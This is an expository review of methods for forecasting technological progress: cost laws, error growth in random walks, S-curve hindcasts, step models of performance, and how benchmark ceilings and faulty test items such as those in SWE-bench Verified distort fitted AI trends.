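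Cumulative production tends to look exponential even when yearly production does not, because a running total smooths out good and bad years. Lafond and colleagues derived an approximation for the size of this effect. If yearly production grows at an average rate g with random variation σ_q, the variation σ_x in the growth of cumulative production is given by

σ_x² ≈ σ_q²·tanh(g/2)

When production grows by an average of 10% a year, the volatility of growth in cumulative production (σ_x) is only about 22% of the volatility of growth in annual production (σ_q). Cumulative production, the explanatory variable in Wright's law, is therefore very hard to distinguish from the passage of time.

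To tell the two laws apart, researchers need cost data from periods when production sped up, stalled or fell, and Nagy and colleagues had too few such cases. They suspected that Moore's law would do worse over longer periods, partly because earlier work had found information technologies improving faster than exponentially over many decades. Other evidence favours time over production as a predictor of costs. Lafond and colleagues cite research by Magee and others on fields where costs fell exponentially even though experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially. They also cite Funk and Magee's finding that some technologies improved greatly before commercial production began.

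War production offers a better experiment, since governments raised output for military reasons, not because costs had fallen. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of the Second World War which found that extra demand did bring costs down, as Wright's law implies. But even there, Wright's law and a plain exponential trend predicted costs about equally well. Baumgärtner and Farmer conclude that which law forecasts best is still an open question.

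The difference between Moore's law and Wright's law will matter for solar power. If solar and wind deployment kept growing exponentially at its present rate, they would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth has to slow before then. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a median cost of solar electricity in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour using Moore's law, and $12 to $15 using Wright's law under plausible deployment scenarios. This gap is small compared with the uncertainty in either forecast.

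### How errors grow in a random walk

Nagy and colleagues extended a fitted trend line, so their forecasts could start some way from the latest observation. For example, solar prices had been above trend before 2009, so the forecast from that year began with a sudden drop. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, instead used the random walk with drift, which starts from the latest value. This method was more accurate on average, particularly for forecasts a few years ahead, and it let them calculate in advance how large the errors should be.

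Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly change in log cost, m the number of past yearly changes used, and τ the number of years ahead. Farmer and Lafond estimate the drift as the average of the past changes. All the intermediate values cancel in that average, leaving only the first and last observations:

estimated drift = (latest log cost − log cost m years earlier) / m

The forecast can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, one a year, and because they are independent their variances add up to τK². The estimated drift is also off, since it is an average of m noisy changes and so has a variance of K²/m. The forecast repeats this mistake every year, which multiplies the error by τ and its variance by τ². The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

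E[error²] = K²·(τ + τ²/m)

For short forecasts, the first term dominates and the typical error grows with the square root of τ. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon equals the length of the record. Beyond that point, most of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the true rate of progress, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to τ.

The transistor series has 38 yearly costs, and therefore 37 changes, and its K is 0.24 in natural logarithms. The table shows the calculated error of a ten-year forecast based on all 37 changes and on only five.

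| Step | 37 past changes | 5 past changes |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, τ | 10 | 10 |
| Uncertain drift, τ²/m | 2.7 | 20 |
| Sum | 12.7 | 30 |
| Standard deviation, 0.24 × √sum | 0.86 | 1.31 |
| As a factor | 2.4 | 3.7 |

An error of a factor of 2.4 is small relative to the fall in transistor costs, which was 0.50 a year in log terms, or a factor of about 150 in ten years. The range within one standard deviation is a fall of between about 60-fold and 350-fold. For a technology that improved by 2% a year, the same error would be much larger than the improvement over ten years.

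These figures are too low for two reasons. First, K is itself an estimate, which multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This hardly matters with 37 changes but doubles the squared error with five. Second, shocks tend to come in runs, so a year of unusually fast progress is often followed by another. Farmer and Lafond found a strength for this autocorrelation that matches their data as a whole. With that value, the two corrections together raise the factor from 2.4 to about 3.3 for the full record and from 3.7 to about 11 for five changes, although their formula is only rough for such short records.

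### Pooled errors and breaks in trend

A single technology gives too few independent forecasts to test the formula, so Farmer and Lafond pooled the forecast errors from 53 technologies. They first divided each error by the estimate of K for that technology, which put the errors for transistors and milk on the same scale. They based each forecast on only five past changes and made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead.

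The pooled errors grew with the forecast horizon, τ, much as τ + τ²/m predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. To match them, Farmer and Lafond had to set the autocorrelation parameter, θ, to 0.63 for every technology. With that value, the model matched the errors across 20 forecast horizons, and their distribution was close to the predicted one. Simulated datasets of the same size departed from the prediction about as much as the real one did.

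The value of θ is somewhat suspect because Farmer and Lafond chose it to fit the same errors that the model was meant to explain. When they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was about 0.25, which the test rejected. The fitted value may reflect other problems, such as rates of progress that change over time. They also doubt that one value is right for every technology. The close match shows that one adjustment is enough to give realistic error bars for technologies like these, but it doesn't show that the adjustment describes how their costs actually change.

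Several of the series contain clear breaks, where the rate of progress changes. The random walk doesn't model breaks separately, but the pool includes the forecasts made before and during them, so the error bars already reflect how often breaks occurred in these technologies and how large they were. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks happen but are not common or large enough to make forecasting useless.

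They also tested whether older data improved forecasts. Errors kept shrinking as the window grew from 4 to 16 past changes, roughly as expected if each technology had a constant rate of progress. If rates changed often, forecasts using only the last few years would have done better. Fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test longer windows.

The one sign of slowing was that costs tended to end up higher than the exponential predicted at long forecast horizons. This bias was statistically significant only beyond 11 years, where few technologies had data series long enough to be included. Exponential forecasts would make this kind of error if progress followed S-curves, but the bias is too weak to show that an S-curve would have forecast better.

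One of Farmer and Lafond's real forecasts can now be checked. Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the central forecast, a fall of 0.10 a year in log terms, implied about $0.30 by 2023. Baumgärtner and Farmer give a typical cost of $0.26 for that year, in 2020 dollars. After adjusting for inflation, the forecast was about 30% too high, well within its standard deviation of roughly a factor of two. Baumgärtner and Farmer also report that renewable costs have typically stayed within the method's 95% intervals. But solar and wind are a small sample, and Farmer and Lafond chose solar as their example when it was already known for falling quickly in price.

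The decline in a technology's total cost can slow even when each component follows its past trend, as wind power shows. Baumgärtner and Farmer split its cost into turbines, which have become about 4% cheaper a year, and the rest of the investment, such as installation, which has not become cheaper. As turbines get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the total. They expect wind electricity to cost $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off at about $35. An exponential fitted to the total cost would miss this floor. Solar has no such floor in their forecast, because installation costs have fallen about as fast as module costs.

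### Wright's law with the future filled in

Lafond and colleagues repeated the hindcasts with 51 of the 53 technologies. They dropped DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. Their version of Wright's law also starts from the latest cost and predicts each year's change in cost from that year's change in cumulative production. As in the earlier study, the Wright's law forecasts used the true future production, while the Moore's law forecasts used only past costs.

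Despite this advantage, Wright's law did only slightly better. The two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. Wright's lead was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts. Lafond and colleagues contrast this result with a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth, which found Wright's law much better than a time trend.

The expected squared error of Wright's law explains why advance knowledge of production helped so little:

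E[error²] = σ²·(τ + (τ²/m)·r_f²/(s² + r_p²))

In this formula, σ is the noise in yearly cost changes that production growth doesn't explain, r_p and r_f are the average past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and s is how much that growth varied in the past. If growth never varies, s is zero and r_f equals r_p, so the formula reduces to Farmer and Lafond's formula for Moore's law. Erratic past production makes s larger and the error smaller, because the forecaster has seen how cost responds to different rates of growth. Production of most of the 51 products had grown too smoothly to show this.

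One step in preparing the data probably brought the two laws closer together. Most records begin after a product was already on sale, so Lafond and colleagues had to estimate how much had been produced before then. They did this by assuming that production had always grown exponentially at its average observed rate, and the two laws agree when production grows exponentially.

In a real forecast using Wright's law, any error in predicted production would also carry over into the predicted cost. With the exponent for solar modules, overestimating the growth of cumulative production by 0.10 a year for ten years would add 0.38 to the log error, a factor of nearly 1.5. This could easily outweigh the small lead Wright's law had in the hindcasts. Lafond and colleagues recommend Moore's law for forecasts in which growth continues as before, since it is simpler and almost as accurate. Wright's law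 is more useful for deciding how much to produce, if production really does lower cost.

### Models against expert judgement

In *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared forecasts from models based on Wright's and Moore's laws with forecasts from expert surveys. They checked forecasts for six energy technologies, starting at various past dates, against costs in 2019. The models did better overall, but both models and experts underestimated progress for almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues thought this was probably due to policies and market changes across the energy sector.

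That last result is a reason for caution about error bars from pooled data, because pooling assumes that forecast errors for different technologies are unrelated. If a common cause speeds up six technologies at once, six misses in the same direction provide little more evidence than one would. Six technologies checked in a single year are also a small test, so the models' advantage over experts is less certain than the thousands of hindcasts behind them might suggest.

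Other comparisons support the same conclusion. Farmer and Lafond cite a history of nuclear power in the United States in which expert cost forecasts were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer say that past projections from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, energy and climate and inform much climate policy, greatly overestimated the cost of renewables, whereas forecasts from cost trends did well.

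Part of the problem was out-of-date figures. Baumgärtner and Farmer found that 85% of about 570 scenarios from 13 of these models gave higher solar investment costs for 2040 than their own median forecast. Many scenarios had started from costs that were already too high, and correcting the starting values brought most of them into line with the forecast. A random walk avoids this mistake as long as the forecaster starts it from the latest observation.

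### Which technologies the tests left out

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs showed a statistically significant fall. The 13 they excluded include crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity (whose cost rose by about 13% a year in their series). They also excluded Brazilian ethanol because, although its cost fell by about 5% a year, its yearly noise of 0.22 made the fall uncertain.

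Farmer and Lafond selected their 53 technologies using each one's complete record, including the years that the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A technology that improved for ten years and then stalled was therefore less likely to be included than one that kept improving. A forecaster in the tenth year could not have told the two apart. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random halves of their dataset, but this doesn't remove the bias, because every half came from the same 53 technologies. Their error bars apply to technologies that are known to keep improving, and are probably too narrow for one that has only improved so far.

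Nagy and colleagues did not require costs to fall, so this problem affects their results less. Cane sugar, one of the technologies they found easiest to forecast, is among the 13 that Farmer and Lafond excluded. However, Nagy and colleagues required at least ten unbroken years of both cost and production figures, which are rarely available for products that failed early. Many of the series came from published studies of experience curves, and the researchers may have preferred products that showed one. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge a strong sample bias for this reason.

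The mix of technologies is also narrow. Chemicals make up most of the 53, and many of their series stop around 1972 because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published that year. These series therefore exclude the 1973 oil shock, which sharply raised the price of the raw material for many of those chemicals and would have been a hard test of the exponential trend.

Nearly all the series measure cost per unit. An exponential suits this measure because a cost can keep halving without reaching zero. But cost per unit leaves out improvements in quality. A television from the end of a series counts the same as one from the beginning, even though it was much better. Farmer and Lafond think better units of measurement would make the forecasts more accurate.

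### What carries over to AI

None of these tests included a measure of AI capability. The closest AI equivalent to their data would be the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance. Benchmark scores are much less similar, because they have a ceiling. Time horizons can keep doubling, but they have grown faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. METR's doubling time of 207 days implies growth of about 1.2 a year in the natural logarithm, compared with 0.84 a year for DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53.

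Technologies that improved faster were also noisier. Farmer and Lafond found that the noise, K, was roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For DNA sequencing K was 0.83, so a single year's shock could easily change the cost by a factor of more than two. The same formula would put K at about 0.95 for something that improved as fast as time horizons. This estimate extrapolates beyond the range of the data and from costs to capabilities, so it is only a reason to distrust narrow error bars on a fast trend.

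The error formula is a better guide to how much a short record can support. In a random walk, frequent model releases don't make up for a history of only a few years. Switching from yearly to monthly data multiplies both τ and m by 12 and divides K² by 12, which leaves the expected squared error unchanged. More releases help average out measurement error, but only a longer history improves the estimate of the drift. With six years of data, uncertainty about the drift accounts for a quarter of the expected squared error two years ahead and half of it six years ahead.

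Pooling data across AI benchmarks is also harder. Farmer and Lafond calibrated their error bars on dozens of products with fairly separate histories. AI benchmarks mostly test the same few families of models, so a breakthrough or a slowdown would affect many benchmarks at once. Treating 50 benchmarks as 50 independent technologies would greatly overstate the evidence.

Sahal's identity also applies to AI, with training compute replacing production. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) observe that time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. An exponential in time and a power law in compute therefore both fit that history, just as Moore's and Wright's laws both fit the history of most of the 62 technologies. Suppose compute had doubled every six months and time horizons every seven. The power law's exponent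 would be 6/7. If compute then began to double only once a year, the power law would predict that time horizons double every 14 months, while the exponential would still predict every seven.

Whitfill and colleagues use a model in which spending on compute also improves algorithms, and derive that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. Historical data can't confirm that relationship while both keep growing steadily. Scaling experiments can deliberately vary compute, so they provide the variation that most of the cost data lacked.

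## Tests of S-curves and step models on technology adoption and performance

S-curves had little chance to do well in the tests on historical costs, because a cost can keep halving. They should suit adoption better, since the size of the market sets a limit. For example, no more than 100% of households can own a telephone. A technology's performance must have limits too, but often nobody knows what they are. Among AI measures, benchmark scores are more like adoption, and time horizons are more like performance.

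Even in adoption, the ceiling may be far below 100%. *An evaluation of the time-varying extended logistic, simple logistic, and Gompertz models* (Trappey and Wu, 2008) gives the example of a computer game that reaches only 10% of its market before another game replaces it. Forecasters therefore usually have to estimate the ceiling along with the rest of the curve.

### Simple and flexible S-curves

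In *Forecasting with growth curves*, Meade and Islam (1995) compared 17 growth curves on 25 series of telephone ownership from 15 countries. They fitted each curve to 20 years of data and tested it on the next 10 or 11 years. The simple logistic, the Gompertz curve and the local logistic (a logistic made to pass through the latest observation) forecast significantly better than more flexible forms such as the extended logistic. Extra constants made the forecasts worse, as they did for Nordhaus's law in the cost hindcasts.

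Telephones were an easy case in one respect. Trappey and Wu point out that they spread over more than 30 years, long enough for the inflection point to show, which makes the ceiling of a simple curve much easier to estimate. They ran their own test on 22 electronic products in Taiwan, 16 of which had only 14 to 18 quarterly sales figures. Their preferred model was a logistic whose ceiling moves over time:

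y(t) = (1 − d·e^(−ct)) / (1 + a·e^(−bt))

Here c and d control how the ceiling changes. Trappey and Wu held back the last five observations of each series and concluded that the curve with the moving ceiling was better suited to short-lived products, which it fitted 70% better than the two simple curves did.

The comparison gave the moving-ceiling model an advantage, however. Trappey and Wu fitted that model, including its ceiling, directly to the data. For the simple logistic and the Gompertz curve, they tried several ceilings chosen in advance and fitted the other constants on a transformed scale, but scored all three models on the original scale. Five quarters is also a much shorter forecast horizon than ten years. The result gives reason to doubt fixed ceilings for short-lived products, but it doesn't overturn the finding on telephones.

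Choosing between the simple curves is harder than rejecting the complicated ones. In *Technological Forecasting* (1998), Meade and Islam sorted 29 models into three classes by when their inflection point comes, and tested them on simulated data. They could identify the right class more easily than the best model within it. Combined forecasts from several models tended to beat those from individual models. Combining helps when models err in different directions, so it helps little if every model puts the ceiling too low.

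### S-curves against a time-series baseline

Tests of this kind show which S-curve forecasts best, but not whether a forecaster needs an S-curve at all. In *Beyond S-curves*, Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022) compared S-curves with ARIMA, a standard family of time-series models that assumes no life cycle. Their version predicts each month's value from the previous month's value and forecast error. They used monthly counts of new preprints on arXiv in 148 research fields as a proxy for technological development.

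For each field they made two three-year forecasts. The first used only the first third of the record, to imitate an emerging technology, and the second used the first two thirds, to imitate an established one. They also trained a neural network on many fields at once and tested all three methods on a random sample of at most about 15 of the remaining fields. The table gives the average absolute percentage errors of the S-curve and ARIMA.

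| Forecasts | S-curve, mean | S-curve, median | ARIMA, mean | ARIMA, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 148 fields, both stages | 985% | 36% | 50% | 38% |
| Sample, emerging stage | 5,876% | 43% | 60% | 52% |
| Sample, established stage | 35% | 23% | 50% | 27% |

The S-curve's typical forecast was slightly better than ARIMA's, but its worst forecasts were far too high. With 15 fields in the sample, a single forecast about 880 times too high would be enough to produce a mean error of 5,876%. Glavackij and colleagues traced these failures to emerging fields that had not yet grown much, such as genomics in the early 2000s. An S-curve must include a growth phase. When the data contained none, the fitting program placed the start of one at the end of the record, which slightly improved the fit but made the forecast much worse.

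They concluded that forecasters should prefer ARIMA to S-curves. That is sound advice for emerging fields, but in established fields the S-curve had the lower error on both measures. Its median error there was also slightly below the neural network's 25%. In emerging fields the network had the lowest median error, 32%, probably because it had learned from other fields what usually happens next. Paper counts are also an unusual test for an S-curve, because a field's monthly output has no ceiling comparable to the size of a market.

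### Estimated ceilings are usually too low

A runaway growth phase is the rarer of two errors that come from fitting S-curves early. The more common one is a ceiling that is too low. Benjamin Wagenvoort measured this bias in an Oxford doctoral thesis, Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, by simulating logistic curves whose ceilings he knew. He relied on a transformation that turns a logistic curve into a straight line:

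ln( y / (L − y) ) = b(t − t₀) + noise

For any guess at the ceiling L, an analyst can calculate the left-hand side from the data and fit a line to it. The estimate of L is the guess whose line has the smallest sum of squared errors. Wagenvoort applied this method to 10,000 simulated series, each with 50 yearly observations, a growth rate of 0.3 a year and noise of 0.1 on the transformed scale.

When the data stopped at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was about 40% of the true value, and the middle half of the estimates lay between 20% and 55%. The median estimate of the midpoint was seven years ahead, when the true midpoint was ten years ahead. A typical forecast followed the true curve up to about 20% of the ceiling and then fell below the curve. The bias disappeared only once the data covered 30 to 40% of the curve. Estimates of the growth rate were roughly right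 at every stage.

Wagenvoort also fitted the curve directly to the untransformed values, which is the more common method. The median estimate improved to about 70% of the true ceiling, but the middle half of the estimates now ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it. Most forecasts were too low, but a few enormous ceiling estimates made the average forecast far too high. Glavackij and colleagues also fitted their S-curves by a non-linear procedure, and their results also had moderate typical errors and a few huge ones.

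The bias also appeared with Gompertz curves and other kinds of noise. The trade-off between ceiling and midpoint in early data explains why the estimates vary widely, but not fully why most of them are too low. The evidence for that bias comes from the simulations, so its size may differ for kinds of noise they did not include.

Wagenvoort proposes correcting the estimated ceiling with simulations. The analyst estimates the growth rate and noise from the real data, simulates many curves with those values and a known ceiling, and measures how far the estimated ceilings fall below the known one at the same stage of growth. If they typically reach 40% of the true ceiling, the analyst divides the real estimate by 0.4. In simulations, this removed most of the bias when growth had reached 5% of the ceiling, although the middle half of the corrected estimates still ranged from about 60% to 125%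 of the true value. The correction worked less well with noise of 0.2, and Wagenvoort estimates the noise in solar capacity at about 0.52. His corrected forecast that solar capacity would grow fivefold between 2024 and 2030 is therefore weakly supported. The forecast also implies growth of about 30% a year, close to the present rate, so over six years it hardly differs from an exponential.

### Hindcasts on 120 adoption histories

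Simulated curves follow the assumed equation exactly, and real technologies don't. In a chapter written with Joel Dyer, François Lafond and Doyne Farmer, Wagenvoort tested S-curves on 120 real histories, from twelfth-century monasteries to mobile phones. They favour the Bertalanffy-Richards curve, often just called the Richards curve, which has an extra constant β for asymmetry:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−βb(t − t₀)))^(1/β)

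Its growth rate is b·(1 − (y/L)^β). The curve is a logistic when β = 1 and becomes a Gompertz curve as β approaches zero, if the growth rate is rescaled. Wagenvoort and his co-authors set β to 2/3 for every technology, which puts the inflection point at 46% of the ceiling. Growth also slows earlier than in a logistic. At 10% of the ceiling, the growth rate has fallen to 78% of its initial value, compared with 90% for a logistic.

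After they rescaled each technology to a common size and speed, one such curve, fitted in hindsight, accounted for 93% of the variation in all 120 histories. For the hindcasts, they cut each history off when adoption reached 5%, 10%, 25% or 50% of its eventual ceiling. They started every forecast with the same broad assumptions about the ceiling, growth rate and noise, and updated these using only the data before the cut-off.

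The table gives the typical absolute log error, averaged over all later stages of adoption. The typical signed error is in brackets, where a negative value means the forecasts were too low.

| Adoption at cut-off | Richards | Logistic | Gompertz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of ceiling | 0.90 (−0.07) | 1.05 (−0.02) | 1.01 (−0.64) |
| 10% | 0.72 (+0.07) | 0.77 (+0.20) | 0.63 (−0.33) |
| 25% | 0.56 (+0.11) | 0.63 (+0.15) | 0.38 (−0.13) |
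| 50% | 0.34 (+0.30) | 0.48 (+0.24) | 0.26 (+0.12) |

The chapter describes the forecasts as typically accurate to within a factor of two, even from the 5% cut-off, but its figures show larger errors at later stages of adoption. From that cut-off, the Richards curve was typically off by a factor of 1.5 when adoption reached 10% of the ceiling, 2.8 at half the ceiling and 2.4 at the ceiling (log errors of 0.37, 1.02 and 0.87). This is still a good result for a forecast that may look decades ahead from the first twentieth of a curve.

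The evidence for preferring the Richards curve to the Gompertz curve is also mixed. The Richards curve had the lowest average error from the 5% cut-off, but the Gompertz curve had the lowest from the other three. Wagenvoort attributes the Gompertz curve's success to a downward bias that happened to cancel other errors. This is plausible for the 10% cut-off, but at 25% the two curves were biased by similar amounts in opposite directions, and at 50% the Gompertz curve had both the smaller bias and the smaller error.

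The uncertainty ranges provide a stronger argument for the Richards curve. In forecasts from early cut-offs, far too many outcomes landed above the Gompertz ranges. The Richards forecasts also ran too low, but less often, and widening their ranges corrected most of the problem, even for technologies that weren't used to set the adjustment. Forecasters therefore have good reason to use the Richards curve for probabilities early in a technology's growth, though the Gompertz might give a better single estimate later on.

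The test involved some hindsight. The team chose β after looking at the complete histories. More importantly, they kept only technologies that had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling. This and other filters reduced 1,362 series to 120. Results were similar on a less strictly filtered set of 154. However, the selection favours technologies that levelled off, so the test can compare one S-curve with another but can't show how often a growing technology follows an S-curve.

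### Solar power and bends predicted too early

Solar power is the standard example of a technology that outgrew its forecasts. Wagenvoort cites research by Way and colleagues showing that forecasts by the International Energy Agency (IEA) consistently underestimated the adoption of solar and wind. Even the agency's ambitious pathway to net-zero emissions has solar growth slowing down almost at once. The pathway's milestones, which Wagenvoort lists, imply these growth rates:

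| Period | Solar capacity, terawatts | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2030 | 2.2 to 5.5 | 16% |
| 2030 to 2035 | 5.5 to 12.5 | 18% |
| 2035 to 2040 | 12.5 to 17.8 | 7% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 17.8 to 24.2 | 3% |

Solar has recently been growing by about 30% a year. At that rate, capacity would pass the 2030 milestone in 2028 and reach nearly 11 terawatts by 2030. The pathway is one way to meet a climate target, not a forecast, so faster growth would not make it wrong. But it does show that even a scenario meant to be demanding can include an immediate slowdown in growth for which there is little evidence in the data.

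Wagenvoort suggests that ceiling bias helps explain why forecasts of renewable energy have been too low. This may be true of forecasts made by fitting S-curves. But the IEA's scenarios come from energy-system models with assumptions about policy and the economy, so a statistical bias in curve fitting can't be the direct cause. Outdated cost estimates, which affected many climate-policy models, are a more direct explanation.

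Wagenvoort and his co-authors can estimate solar's ceiling only very roughly from the data. They estimate that solar has reached between 0.3% and 14% of its ceiling, with a median of 2.2%. They expect it to supply about 80 petawatt-hours of useful energy a year in 2050, ten times the typical figure in 1,837 scenarios collected for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Their 90% range is 13 to 470 petawatt-hours.

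The median may depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Before any data are included, their method assumes that the most likely ceiling is 36 times the current level, and the estimate for solar is about 45 times. The top of the range also doesn't account for what is known about demand. The world now uses about 80 petawatt-hours of useful energy a year. If that grew by 2% a year, it would reach about 134 petawatt-hours in 2050, less than a third of the upper end of the solar forecast.

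Solar's history is a good reason not to assume that a bend is near, but wind shows that a trend in the same industry can slow sooner than planners expect. The wind data were informative enough to outweigh the starting assumptions, and they put wind at about 43% of its ceiling. The median forecast for wind in 2050 is about 5 petawatt-hours, below the typical official scenario.

### Performance that improves in steps

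Unlike adoption, performance is not limited by the size of a market, and it may not follow a smooth curve. For *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) collected 804 technology-years of data on 25 technologies in six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each year they recorded the best performance of any product on sale, such as lumens per watt for lamps. This measure stays flat until a better product comes out, then jumps.

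Their model, Step And Wait, forecasts the size of the next jump and the time until it arrives. It treats both as random, with averages that differ between technologies, and it combines a technology's own history with that of the others. If other explanatory factors are left out, the formula for the next jump reduces to a weighted average:

next step = w·(the technology's own average step) + (1 − w)·(typical step across technologies), where w = n/(n + c)

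Here n is the number of steps so far and c is a constant estimated from the data. A new technology has n = 0, so its forecast depends entirely on the other technologies, and its own record gets more weight with each step. The wait before the next step is predicted the same way. The forecast stays flat for the predicted wait, rises by the predicted step and then repeats this pattern.

Steps varied greatly in size and frequency. The model predicted that, on average, magnetic storage would improve by about 40% every 15 months and incandescent lamps by about 12% every 20 years.

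Sood and colleagues held back the last five years of each series, all of which ended in 2009, and compared Step And Wait with eight alternatives. These included two other models with irregular jumps, Gupta and Tobit II, and a forecast of no change. The researchers also ran most of the models with added information, such as the year a technology was introduced and how many technologies it competed with. The table gives the median errors in natural logarithms.

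| Model | Without added information | With added information |
|---|---|---|
| Step And Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass (an S-curve from marketing) | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Regression on yearly changes | – | 0.55 |

Step And Wait came first, with a typical miss of a factor of 1.22. Among the models without added information, a forecast of no change came second, with a typical miss of a factor of 1.27. When Sood and colleagues measured errors as percentages and included the added information, Step And Wait only tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz models.

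The results for individual technologies suggest that Step And Wait's advantage came from correctly predicting periods without change. With added information, it had the lowest error for ten of the 25 technologies. For five of those ten, including copper cables and optical storage, its error was zero to two decimal places, probably because performance stayed flat and the model predicted a wait. It did worse when performance changed a lot. The exponential missed by a factor of more than 1.8 for seven technologies, and for six of these, including LED lamps, laser printers and fibre optics, Step And Wait missed by even more. For LED lamps, its average log error was 1.39, about four times the average step it predicted, so it almost certainly failed to predict a surge.

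### Moore's law on cost and on performance

Sood and colleagues' conclusion that Moore's law does not generalise across markets is compatible with the good record of exponential trends on cost, because the two findings concern different hypotheses. Sood and colleagues took Moore's law to mean that performance doubles every 18 months, a growth rate of 0.46 a year in natural logarithms. Only wireless data transfer, at 0.60, exceeded that rate, and only fibre optics, at 0.44, came close. Even magnetic storage took 28 months to double. The cost studies allowed each technology its own rate, so slow growth in lamps or batteries is not evidence against their hypothesis.

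Sood and colleagues tested an exponential with a separate rate for each technology, and without added information it had the largest error. Part of the reason is how they measured performance. The median wait between steps in their model's predictions was about four and a half years, so a typical technology would make only about one step in the five-year test. The median growth rate in their exponential fits was 0.13 a year. If a technology with that rate did not improve during the test, a forecast of no change would have no error, but the exponential would be too high by 0.13 after one year and 0.65 after five, an average error of 0.39.

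An exponential has less of this problem with average costs, which change a little almost every year. The problem should also shrink at longer forecast horizons, because 20 years would usually contain four or five steps and their timing would matter less. Sood and colleagues didn't test this, and their five-year results come from a single period for each technology. Those results are strong evidence against expecting steady yearly gains in a record of best performance, but weak evidence about the long-run trend.

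Sood and colleagues found that their smooth curves generally forecast better when they shifted them to pass through the last known value, as the local logistic did for telephones. Starting from the latest observation had also improved the cost forecasts.

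## How benchmark ceilings distort a fitted trend

A benchmark's ceiling seems easier to identify than a market's, because no model can score above 100%. But scores can still be hard to extrapolate, because the score curve can bend sharply while the underlying ability keeps improving at a constant rate.

Suppose ability rises by one logit a year. The logit of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)), the log of the odds, so each extra logit multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e (about 2.7). On a sound test, the score is the logistic function of ability. The table also shows the same models' scores on a test where they can guess among four options, and on one where 16% of the questions are faulty and nobody can get them right.

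| Year | Ability, logits | Sound test | Four-option guessing | 16% faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 5% | 29% | 4% |
| 2 | −2 | 12% | 34% | 10% |
| 3 | −1 | 27% | 45% | 23% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 63% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 80% | 61% |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 91% | 74% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 96% | 80% |

On the sound test, a forecaster in year 3 has seen scores rise by an average of 11 points a year. Extending that line from the latest score predicts 49% for year 5, but the actual score is 73%. By then the last three scores have risen by 23 points a year, and a line through them predicts 96% for year 6 and an impossible 119% for year 7. An exponential fitted to the first three years misses by more, predicting about 150% for year 5. In year 7, an analyst who sees gains of 23, 15 and 7 points over the last three years might conclude that progress is coming to an end.

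Ability rose by exactly one logit every year, so the bend in the scores comes from the test's ceiling. Converting the scores back to logits gives a straight line. A quicker check is the share of wrong answers, which fell from 27% to 12% to 5% over the last three years, more than halving each time.

### Guessing and faulty questions

The conversion to logits works only if scores really run from 0 to 100%. More generally,

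score = g + (u − g)·σ(ability)

where g is the score from random guessing and u is the best attainable score. Suppose an analyst ignores the 25% floor on the guessing test and converts its raw scores to logits. Ability then appears to rise by 0.25 between years 1 and 2 and by 0.98 between years 6 and 7, so steady progress looks like acceleration. Faulty questions have the opposite effect. The apparent gain shrinks from 0.99 in the first year to 0.34 in the last. A test with both flaws would produce an S-curve even on the logit scale.

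Epoch AI's rescaling, (score − g)/(u − g), removes both effects if g and u are known. For the hardest tier of the first version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* gives an error rate of 40%, so a raw score of 30% would be rescaled to 50%. The guessing rate of a multiple-choice test is easy to work out, but finding the error rate means checking the questions, and a first check can miss many errors.

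### The faults of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers screened 1,699 candidate tasks, with three reviewing each. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit meant to establish whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

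The auditors had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of these tasks (59.4%). The faulty tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so the ceiling for an honest solver is about 84%.

The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a hidden test that required one particular implementation. One test imported a function by a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

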